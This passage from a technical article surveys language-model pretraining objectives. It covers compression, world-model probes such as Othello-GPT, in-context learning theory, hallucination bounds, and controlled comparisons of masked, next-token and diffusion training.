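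RLP's largest gain came on an intermediate version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, which averaged 61.3 after RLP, compared with 42.8 for a version that had continued ordinary pretraining. After both went through the same post-training, they scored 68.1 and 65.3. The gap narrowed probably because post-training teaches much of the same habit of reasoning before answering. This was an experiment on a released model's checkpoint, so it doesn't show that RLP is part of any developer's standard training.

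*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) extends the idea from single tokens to longer segments. The model predicts either the next segment or a missing one, given the text on both sides of the gap. Its reward depends on how the prediction compares with the original segment.

All three methods still count as self-supervised in the sense used here, because the reward comes from the text and not from an annotator. But the text contains a target only for the prediction, so training can reward the reasoning only for its effect on the prediction. Dong and colleagues' model had learned to reason from another model whose own training relied on checkable answers, so their result depends on supervision from outside the text. RLP is more clearly self-supervised because it starts from a base model, and training on academic papers alone raised the average from 34.2 to 41.7.

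## Why predicting text can teach grammar, facts and reasoning

Nearly all the objectives so far train a model to recover missing text, but people mostly want models for other tasks. The argument that predicting text prepares a model for them has four premises:

1. The loss falls whenever the model captures anything that makes text more predictable.
2. Grammar, facts and reasoning all shape text, so they make it more predictable.
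3. Training finds these regularities, and not only shallow shortcuts.
4. What the model learns this way is useful for other tasks.

Mathematics can settle only the first of these.

### Prediction as compression

Arithmetic coding makes Shannon's link between prediction and compression exact. If a model gives a token probability p, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits.

The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet" and the model gives "are" a probability of 0.40, as before. If "are" is first on the list, its share runs from 0 to 0.40. The next token is "are", so the program keeps that share and divides it again for the token after it. If "in" comes first with a probability of 0.30 and "on" comes second with 0.10, "in" gets 0 to 0.12 and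 "on" gets 0.12 to 0.16. To store "are on", the program needs only enough binary digits to identify a range that fits inside the share for "on". The five digits 00100 are enough, because every binary fraction that starts with them lies between 0.125 and 0.15625. A receiver with the same model makes the same divisions and uses the digits to recover "are", then "on".

The final range has a width of 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04, and −log₂ 0.04 = 4.64, which rounds up to five bits. Over a long text the rounding adds only a bit or two in total, so

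bits for the text ≈ −Σ log₂ p(token t | all earlier tokens)

This is the next-token loss summed over the text, using base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones. The example sentence had a total loss of 24.45, or about 35 bits. Its 40 characters take up 320 bits in an ordinary text file.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used language models to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The last column includes the model's size.

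| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia plus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Transformer trained on Wikipedia, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |

The small transformer more than doubles the size of images and speech, because it makes confident predictions that are wrong for anything but text. Llama 2 compresses images better than PNG (58.5% of original size) and speech better than FLAC (30.3%), two formats designed for images and sound.

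Llama 2's training data may have included much of this Wikipedia text, and the model's parameters take up 14 times as much space as the text being compressed. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, compressed news articles from 2026, published about a year after the Qwen3 models came out, so the models couldn't have memorised them. gzip needed 3.03 bits per byte of text, Qwen3-0.6B needed 0.80 and Qwen3-14B needed 0.60. These figures leave out the parameters, which take up far more space than the articles. If the parameters are counted, Greene estimates that Qwen3-0.6B would compress better than zstd, a newer relative of gzip, only on about 2.9 gigabytes of text or more.

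Prequential coding avoids sending the parameters. The sender and the receiver start with identical random networks. The sender encodes each batch of text with the current network, and then both sides train on that batch before moving to the next. The total file size is the sum of the losses over the training run, plus a short program. Memorising a text that appears only once does not reduce the file size, because the sender encodes that text before the network trains on it.

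Capturing any regularity in the text lowers the loss, whether it is a rule of reasoning or repeated boilerplate. Memorizing a cookie notice that appears on a million web pages may save far more bits than learning a rule of logic.

### The last word of a detective story

Writers follow grammar, describe things that happened and draw conclusions, so a model that can do the same should need fewer bits to encode their text. As a simple example, if learning Marie Curie's birthplace raises the probability a model assigns to "Warsaw" from 0.01 to 0.90, the model needs 6.5 fewer bits each time the fact comes up.

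The usual example for reasoning comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in a conversation with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He imagines a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces the culprit's name, which the model has to predict. Sutskever thinks that predicting such words better requires more understanding of the text, which he calls "a projection of the world".

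In a murder mystery with six equally likely suspects, the culprit's name adds 2.58 bits to the loss. If a model has worked out the answer and is 90% sure of it, the name adds only 0.15 bits. At five bits a word, a novel of 100,000 words takes up 500,000 bits, so reasoning out the answer lowers the total by only about 0.0005%. A model could also get some of that reduction without reasoning, by learning which kind of character usually turns out to be guilty or by remembering the culprit's name from a review.

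The thought experiment shows that a perfect predictor would have to reason, but not that training produces such a predictor. Training rewards reasoning much more strongly in text where nearly every line depends on the ones before it, such as computer code or a worked solution to a maths problem. Sutskever himself said in 2023 that the models' reasoning was not yet as good as some of their other abilities.

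### A board inside the network

Researchers can more easily test whether a model learns the process behind a text, or only surface patterns, when they know exactly what that process is. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the board game Othello for this in *Emergent World Representations*. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained a small GPT, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move, such as "C5", from a list of earlier moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill. The researchers gave it no information about the rules or the existence of a board.

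Suppose 30 squares are empty and 10 of them are legal moves, all equally likely. A model that tracks only which squares are empty has a loss of 4.91 bits on the next move, and one that also tracks the colours has a loss of 3.32. Keeping track of the board therefore reduces the loss by about 1.6 bits on nearly every move, compared with a single saving of 2.4 bits in the novel.

Li and colleagues trained probes to find out whether the network represented the board. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from the network's internal vectors, in this case whether each square is empty, black or white. The table shows each probe's error rate at its best layer.

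| Network | Illegal moves | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on 20 million random legal games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Memorisation doesn't explain the network's legal moves. When Li and colleagues retrained it without any game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

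The same nonlinear probe did badly on the untrained network, whose vectors also contain some information about the moves. This suggests that the probe was not working out the board by itself. Li and colleagues then changed the trained network's vectors until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using the information about the board.

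*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe works well if it has to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's. The earlier linear probe had to tell black from white, and its poor results had wrongly suggested that the model represented the board only nonlinearly. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test on seven language models, including T5, BART and Llama 2, and found that all of them learned the board's layout, with similar features.

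None of this proves that a network has learned the rules as a person would state them. Thousands of narrow rules, each covering a few squares in one arrangement, could give nearly the same probe results but fail in rare positions. Othello is also close to a best case, because the board affects every token and the training games cover it evenly. The network trained on about 110,000 championship games represented the board much less accurately.

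The evidence from ordinary language is more mixed. Sutskever describes an early OpenAI network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and had a single neuron that tracked whether the review was positive. But Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, cite two studies in which BERT relied on shortcuts. In one, BERT did surprisingly well at judging arguments, then fell to chance when the researchers added negated versions of the examples. In the other, it judged whether one sentence followed from another largely by how many words they shared. Both studies fine-tuned BERT first, so the shortcuts may have come from the fine-tuning data.

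The star-graph puzzle is a clearer counterexample, because the model learned a shortcut that left too little training signal for it to learn to find the first step. Models seem to learn a regularity when it often reduces prediction loss and no easier pattern provides most of the same reduction. This claim is weaker than the usual premise, but it covers a lot of grammar and many common facts.

### Classification as sentence completion

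Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, point out that many classification tasks can be rewritten as next-word prediction, which helps explain why a model trained only to predict text can be useful for other tasks. For example, one can classify a film review by adding "This movie is" to the end and comparing the probabilities of "good" and "boring" as the next word. More generally, a classifier can give every word in the vocabulary a weight, positive for "good" and negative for "boring", add up the weighted probabilities, and label the review positive if the total is above zero.

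They call a task "natural" if a classifier of this kind would do well with the true next-word probabilities. For such tasks they prove that

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

Here ε is the gap between the model's next-token loss and the lowest possible loss. The other three terms describe the task:

- τ is the loss that the classifier would have with perfect probabilities.
- B is the largest weight it gives to any word. It has to be large if the telling words are unlikely to come next, which is why adding "This movie is" helps.
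- γ measures how well the corpus covers the task. If film reviews make up a thousandth of the corpus and are otherwise typical of the task, γ is 0.001.

In the proof, a small gap in cross-entropy means the model's probabilities are close to the true ones, so any weighted sum of them is close too. Dividing by γ allows for the worst case, in which all of the model's errors fall on film reviews.

The bound gives a reason to expect better predictors to be better classifiers, but it is very loose. With B = 10, γ = 0.001 and a gap of only 0.01, the square root comes to about 45, while a classifier that outputs zero for every review has a loss of 1 under one of the loss functions the theorem allows. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a tighter version for errors that are spread more evenly, and leave the behaviour of real networks during training to future work.

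Their experiments are more persuasive. They froze a small GPT-2 and trained simple classifiers on its outputs. The table shows how accurately the classifiers distinguished positive film-review sentences from negative ones and sorted news articles into four topics.

| Input to the classifier | Reviews | Reviews, with added prompt | News | News, with added prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7 | 79.1 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
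| Probabilities of up to 30 relevant words | 82.6 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-2's internal vector | 87.5 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| (Fine-tuning the whole network) | 91.4 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 94.4 |

A classifier that uses thirty of a language model's next-word probabilities comes close to the accuracy of fine-tuning, as the theory predicts. A classifier that uses the model's internal vector does better than one that uses those probabilities, and Saunshi and colleagues say their analysis doesn't fully explain why.

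### Learning a task from the prompt

GPT-3 could often perform a task when given a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. It is puzzling because GPT-3 was not explicitly trained to do this, and ordinary documents rarely look like lists of solved exercises.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that pretraining does ask for something similar. Each document has a hidden topic or format, which they call a concept, and a model has to infer it to predict the later words. A biography on Wikipedia, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Consider the prompt

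Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was

The model should answer "Polish", although "physicist" would also be true. In their account, it averages over the concepts that might lie behind the text:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt), summing over the concepts

Suppose a model initially assigns a 10% probability to the text giving nationalities and 90% to it giving occupations, and each example is ten times as likely under nationalities. The Einstein sentence raises the probability of nationalities to 53%, the Gandhi sentence raises it to 92%, and a third example would raise it to 99%. The model uses the examples to pick out a task it has already learned, not to learn a new one.

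Such a prompt is still odd, because a real biography of Einstein wouldn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that with enough examples the model still makes the best possible prediction, as long as each example adds more evidence about the concept than the jumps between examples take away. They assume that a hidden Markov model, a simple random process, generates each document, that the language model fits the pretraining text perfectly, and that the prompt's concept appears in the pretraining text.

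They also built a small artificial corpus that works this way. Transformers and LSTMs trained on it both learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the data. Larger models learned better from examples than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which the theory does not explain.

It is less certain that large language models actually infer a hidden concept in this way. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later Bayesian accounts with weaker assumptions. But *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models break a rule of Bayesian learning. When the order of the examples doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's predictions shouldn't drift, on average, as it receives further examples drawn from those predictions. Inferring a hidden concept may therefore be a good description of what pretraining encourages, but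 not an exact description of what a network computes.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (July 2026) extended this theory from next-token prediction to masked prediction in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*. They treat a task as a set of question-and-answer pairs. With four pairs, a next-token model predicts the second answer from one earlier pair, the third from two and the fourth from three. A masked model predicts each answer from the other three pairs. Liu, Xie and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error for each objective. As the amount of training data grows, the two bounds shrink at the same rate. If the model is used on tasks that differ from those in training, the bounds get an extra term that grows with the difference.

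Two methods with equally good guarantees can still perform differently, so the guarantees don't make the objectives equal. The setting is also far from real text. The pairs are lists of numbers, their order doesn't matter, and the masked version hides one answer at a time instead of a random share of the tokens. In experiments on learning mathematical functions from examples, a masked model performed about as well as a GPT-2-style one. This result fits the evidence from LLaDA that in-context learning doesn't depend on next-token prediction.

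### The octopus

Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. They define meaning as the link between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. A corpus contains only the expressions, which they call form.

Bender and Koller's best-known illustration has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and messaging each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it went, a stock compliment is a good enough reply. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus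 can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are. GPT-2 continued with "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

One claim in the story is that the octopus can't connect the word "coconut" to coconuts, which is hard to dispute given their definition of meaning. Another is that its replies will eventually reveal this inability. The second claim matters more for the question of what prediction can teach.

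The second claim depends on how much a text reveals about the world. The octopus hears only two people chatting, whereas a web corpus includes instructions for building catapults and accounts of bear attacks. Sutskever says that models trained only on text learn that red is closer to orange than to blue, because information about how things look slowly gets into what people write. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies, because people always have new things to say. But a predictor doesn't have to store a list of replies. Othello-GPT made legal moves in games unlike any in its training data because it had a representation of the board.

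Chat models now give sensible answers to questions about sticks and bears, but this doesn't show what predicting text alone can teach, because many of these models also trained on images and all of them went through post-training. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) concluded that doubts about whether future models could understand language "may be premature", but added that it was far from obvious that they would. Doubts about the narrower question of whether models could behave usefully have turned out to be mostly wrong.

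### What text provably can't reveal

Bender and Koller give a second example, in which a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub and must then say what a program outputs. They argue that code alone contains no information about how to run it. One answer is that programmers write tests, such as a line asserting that x equals 3 just after a line that sets x to 3. Bender and Koller accept that tests contain some of the missing information, but say the learner would have to know how to interpret them.

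In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a perfect learner could learn from such assertions. Their learner can check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. The number of checks has no fixed limit but must be finite. The learner succeeds if it can then tell which expressions have the same value in every context.

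If each expression has the same value in every context, the learner can always succeed. To find the meaning of "2+6", it checks possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value, then uses that string's position as the meaning. Any other expression equal to 8 gets the same position.

This method fails when languages have variables. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages, each with a secret number m that may be infinite. A short program in each language checks whether some number n is less than m. Suppose the learner has tried every n up to 1,000 and the answer was always "true". Then m could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. Whenever the learner stops, some possible value of m would make its conclusion wrong, so no method works for every language in the family.

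The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on practical limits. Someone who could run the programs only finitely many times would face the same difficulty, so it comes from finite evidence as much as from text. If n has an upper limit, the problem goes away. Merrill and colleagues note that a learner can then find the cutoff by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. Their definition also allows no mistakes. They say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold.

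### Why a good predictor makes up birthdays

Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Plausible falsehoods like these are called hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that fits a text distribution well is likely to produce some of them even if the corpus contains no errors.

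The loss explains much of why models guess at facts they don't know. Suppose the corpus nearly always follows "was born on" with a date. If the model knows nothing about the person, its lowest expected loss is 5.90, which it gets by giving each of the 365 dates equal probability. A model that puts 99% of the probability on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates has a loss of 10.5 when the text gives a date. Training therefore favours the first model, which names a date when it writes text and is wrong 364 times out of 365.

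How often this happens depends on how many of the people it writes about are new to it. Alan Turing found a way to estimate such quantities: the share of observations that have occurred exactly once is roughly the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of further statements would be about people whose birthdays don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate and prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

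error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

W is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, W is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18%. With a million examples, the lower bound drops to about 8%, so the bound is strong only for large corpora.

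The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The training text contains no false statements. Real corpora do, which should make matters worse.
- The facts are arbitrary. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so nothing else in the corpus gives it away.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- People ask about the same things, in the same proportions, as the training text does.
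- For the bound to be useful, the model must be roughly calibrated, so that δ is small. Here this means that the statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability make up the same share of its own output as of the corpus.

Calibration is the assumption most open to doubt. Kalai and colleagues defend it by arguing that if a model were badly calibrated in this sense, scaling a group of its probabilities up or down would lower the loss, so training should already have made that adjustment. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but reinforcement learning made it less calibrated.

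None of these assumptions involves next-token prediction. The theorem covers any model that fits the distribution of its training text, so switching to masked diffusion, for example, would not avoid it. But the theorem does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it would be a poor model of the corpus. Post-training can move a model towards answering "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to do so because most benchmarks give no credit for that response, so a model that guesses scores higher.

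The theory also leaves many errors unexplained. In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent references to books and articles that its corpus mentions several times. Models have made both kinds of error. Some such errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it processes tokens such as "EEP" rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly counted one D.

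## Which objective works better in controlled comparisons

BERT beat GPT-1, XLNet beat BERT, and LLaDA came close to Llama 3, but none of these results shows which objective is better. XLNet also had a newer architecture than BERT, and LLaDA and Llama 3 were trained on different text. Training length matters too, since RoBERTa overtook BERT mainly by training longer. An experiment that isolates the objective has to keep the training text, compute, number of parameters, type of attention and evaluation the same.

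In practice, no experiment completely isolates the effect of the objective. Next-token prediction needs causal attention, and masked-word prediction normally uses bidirectional attention, so a difference in scores could come from either the objective or the attention. Masked-word prediction also gets less training signal from the same amount of text, because it scores only the hidden tokens. The evaluation can also favor one objective. Fine-tuning a model to classify whole texts suits bidirectional attention, while ranking multiple-choice answers by their probability suits a model trained to continue text.

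*What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) found that the better objective depends on how the models are evaluated. It compared next-token prediction and span corruption across three designs: an ordinary decoder, a decoder with bidirectional attention over its input, and an encoder-decoder. The models had about 5 billion parameters and trained on about 170 billion tokens. Immediately after pretraining, the ordinary decoder trained with next-token prediction was best at tasks described in a prompt. After further training on many such tasks, models pretrained with span corruption and using bidirectional attention over their input were best. Raffel and colleagues had compared models only after fine-tuning, which helps explain why denoising looked so strong in the T5 experiments.

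### Encoders trained on the same text

For *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters. The main runs used 100 billion tokens of English web text, in the same order for every model. The team then fine-tuned the models on 12 datasets, trying six learning rates (the size of each parameter update) and five random seeds for each, which took more than 15,000 runs.

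Each cell below gives two scores, the first after masked-word prediction at a 40% masking rate and the second after next-token prediction. Each score is an average over three datasets.

| Task | 210 million | 610 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts | 84.9 / 82.8 | 87.0 / 83.6 | 88.2 / 82.7 |
| Finding names | 92.1 / 92.2 | 92.2 / 92.7 | 92.5 / 92.5 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 49.4 / 39.3 | 62.8 / 42.1 | 70.3 / 44.5 |
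| Search | 75.8 / 72.8 | 79.6 / 76.2 | 80.0 / 78.7 |

Masked-word prediction did better than next-token prediction on every task except finding names, which may depend less on the wider context. Much of the gap in question answering comes from one dataset, ReCoRD, on which the largest next-token model scored 4.9 and the masked-word model scored 56.0. On SQuAD, they scored 70.5 and 79.9.

All the models used bidirectional attention during fine-tuning, but the next-token models had never used it before and had at most 1,000 steps to adjust. The experiment therefore fairly compares two ways to make an encoder, but it can't separate the effect of the objective from that of attention.

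Next-token models learned faster at the start. After 5,000 of the 42,000 training steps, the 610-million-parameter next-token model scored 65.2 on search and the masked model scored 54.5. The masked model took the lead in classification by step 10,000 and in search by step 20,000. Next-token models make more predictions per text, which probably explains some of their early lead. They were also less sensitive to the fine-tuning learning rate, which helps developers who can't do dozens of trial runs.

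No masking rate was best for every task. Search scores were highest at 50% for all three model sizes, consistent with Park and colleagues' longer runs. Question-answering scores were highest at 20% for the two smaller sizes and at 40% for the largest. A 30% rate gave the worst question-answering scores at the two larger sizes, and the 1-billion-parameter model scored 8 points lower at 30% than at 40%. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues describe this as a U-shaped curve, but they pretrained only one model per setting, so chance variation in a couple of runs could produce the same shape.

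### Next-token prediction first, then masking

Next-token prediction does better early in training, which suggests using it as a first stage. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained 610-million-parameter models for 42,000 steps in total and switched from next-token to masked-word prediction at different points.

| Share of steps on next-token prediction | Classification | Names | Questions | Search |
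|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| About 25% | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| 50% | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| About 75% | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
| All | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

Models trained on next-token prediction for the first quarter of their steps and masking for the rest beat models trained on masking alone on all four tasks. Part of that lead comes from using a single masking rate for the comparison. Against the best masking-only model for each task, the lead shrinks to 2.8 points in question answering and about 0.3 points elsewhere. An even split did worse than masking alone on question answering, so the best time to switch remains unclear. Starting with next-token prediction helps more when training is short. With only 12,000 steps, it raised the search score from 69.9 to 74.9.

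Finished next-token models are easy to find, so a developer may be able to start with one and skip the first stage of training. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues took fully trained next-token and masked models and trained both for another 22,000 steps with masking. The model that began with next-token training scored slightly higher in classification (88.4 to 87.5) and slightly lower in question answering (66.6 to 67.7).

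*Seq vs Seq* (2025), which introduced the Ettin models, is less favorable to conversion. It compared matching pairs of encoders and decoders, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on the same data. The encoders were better at classification and search at every size, and the decoders were better at generative tasks. An encoder with 400 million parameters scored 91.3 on MNLI, while a decoder with 1 billion scored 89.9. The decoders' lead on generative tasks grew with size, from 1.3 points for the smallest pair to 8.3 for the largest.

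Further masked training of the 400-million-parameter decoder closed most of its gap in search but lowered its MNLI score from 88.2 to 87.6. The two studies may disagree because they used different amounts of training. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' first stage covered 100 billion tokens, and their second was about half as long. Ettin's models trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so a decoder had received far more next-token training before its objective changed.

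### When there is little text

Masked diffusion looks inefficient when a model sees each text only once. Earlier studies found that it needs about 16 times as much compute as next-token prediction to reach the same loss, though *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) has since re-examined that figure. Those studies added new text whenever they added compute, so in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked whether masked diffusion needs the extra compute or the extra text.

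One study trained 100 models with next-token prediction and 100 with masked diffusion on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of web text, repeating the text up to 800 times. With 100 million tokens, next-token prediction reached its lowest loss on unseen text, 3.71, after 50 passes. It then began to overfit, improving on its training text while getting worse on new text. Masked diffusion reached 3.55 after 500 passes and showed no sign of overfitting. The loss reported for masked diffusion is an upper bound on its true loss, so its real lead could be larger.

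Masked diffusion also did better on most downstream tasks. For models trained on 500 million tokens, it scored 79.1 on SciQ, a set of science questions, compared with 67.8 for next-token prediction. On LAMBADA, the scores were 22.3 and 15.1. Next-token prediction was ahead on two of the nine tests.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also fitted a formula for the compute at which masked diffusion catches up:

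C ≈ 192 × U^2.174

U is the number of unique tokens in the corpus and C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. For 100 million tokens, the threshold is about 4.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, enough to train a 250-million-parameter model for about 315 passes through the text. Doubling the text multiplies the threshold by 4.5. For the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives a threshold more than 200,000 times the compute used to train that model. The formula was fitted to much smaller corpora, so it is unreliable at that scale, but it suggests that the result has little bearing on developers who still have plenty of fresh text.

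### Why repetition hurts masked diffusion less

Suppose a model trains repeatedly on the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". In next-token training, it predicts "are" from "The keys to the cabinet" on every pass, so it can eventually memorise the answer. Masked diffusion hides different words on each pass, so the model might predict "are" from "keys" and "table" one time and from "cabinet" and "on" another time.

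Prabhudesai and colleagues tested whether this variety explains the difference. Randomly dropping attention weights or hiding input tokens during next-token training didn't help. They then trained next-token models on each text in its normal order and in some random orders. Every added order lowered the loss on new text and delayed overfitting. With 16 orders, the loss after 100 passes came close to that of masked diffusion.

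*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small experiment that used the same data, number of steps and hardware for both objectives. Next-token prediction learned faster and overfitted earlier. The two runs took almost the same time (107.9 minutes for next-token prediction and 113.0 for masked diffusion), so masked diffusion needs more compute because it learns less per step, not because its steps are slower. The diffusion model's writing was less fluent but much more varied. In 1,000 samples from each model, 93.4% of the diffusion model's openings were unique, compared with 3.3% of the next-token model's.

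### A better-regularised next-token model

Prabhudesai and colleagues set weight decay to 0.1 for both objectives. Weight decay is a form of regularisation (a method that reduces overfitting). It shrinks the parameters slightly at each update, which makes memorising harder. Using the same setting for both objectives may be unfair to next-token prediction, which overfits sooner and so has more to gain from stronger weight decay.

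Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens and tuned the weight decay for next-token prediction. The best values were 8 to 16 times higher than the usual 0.1. They then used the same values for masked diffusion. The table shows the loss on new text.

| Training | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
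|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, usual weight decay | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Masked diffusion, usual weight decay | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Masked diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Next-token, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Next-token, strong weight decay and masked inputs | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.33 |

Strong weight decay in the next-token models removes masked diffusion's lead. This result doesn't prove that next-token prediction is better, because the diffusion losses are upper bounds and Xu and colleagues tuned diffusion less. But the next-token models needed only 16 or 32 passes over the text, while the diffusion runs lasted 500 or 800, so if the losses are about equal, next-token prediction takes far less compute. The compute threshold above therefore mostly shows when masked diffusion beats a next-token model with too little regularisation.

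Random masking still helps. In the last row of the table, the model also predicts the next tokens in a second copy of each text, in which up to half of the input tokens are masked. This extra loss has 0.4 times the weight of the ordinary one. At 1.4 billion parameters, it lowered the average loss from 3.347 to 3.317. Xu and colleagues estimate that masking inputs helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Prabhudesai and colleagues had found no benefit from masking, perhaps because their models had no unmasked copy to learn from and used weak weight decay.

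The largest downstream gain was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score rose from 45.1 to 55.3. Guessing would score 50, so the gain is little evidence of better reading ability.

### One model, two objectives

A developer can also train one model on both objectives throughout. Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-Objective Language Models*, used the loss

loss = α × next-token loss + (1 − α) × masked diffusion loss

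with a single transformer that switches between causal and bidirectional attention. To make the two tasks compatible, each position always predicts the token after it. In "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", the vector at "cabinet" predicts "are", just as in next-token training, but it can also draw on "on the table".

The comparison covered 50 models, each with 470 million parameters and trained on 32 billion tokens. Some models were trained on 32 billion tokens without repetition, while others were trained on a smaller set repeated as many as 128 times. The scores below are averages over nine tasks, where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect. The models used causal attention during evaluation.

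| Passes over the text | Best α | Both objectives | Next-token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63/64 | 26.9 | 26.1 |
| 32 | 3/4 | 23.9 | 22.0 |
| 128 | 1/8 | 19.1 | 9.4 |

When models trained on fresh text, adding a small amount of masked diffusion had almost no effect on their left-to-right performance but a large effect on their performance with bidirectional attention. In the bidirectional test, models trained almost entirely on next-token prediction beat those trained only on masked diffusion. Models learn faster from next-token prediction, and it seems to teach them most of what they need for masked diffusion, much as in the two-stage encoders.

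When the training text is repeated many times, Samuel and Charpentier recommend setting α, the share of training that uses the next-token objective, so that this objective covers the text about 16 times. For 128 passes, α would be 1/8. A model trained on both objectives can also use bidirectional attention over a prompt and causal attention for the answer, with no further training. Using attention this way raised the single-pass model's average score from 26.9 to 27.9.

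The gain at 128 passes may be overstated. Weight decay was again 0.1, so the next-token model's 9.4 is probably worse than it had to be. The original training code also counted the next-token loss twice, so α describes how the text was divided between the objectives, not their exact weights in the loss. Samuel and Charpentier expect the method to work at larger sizes but haven't tested this.

### Perplexity can pick the wrong model

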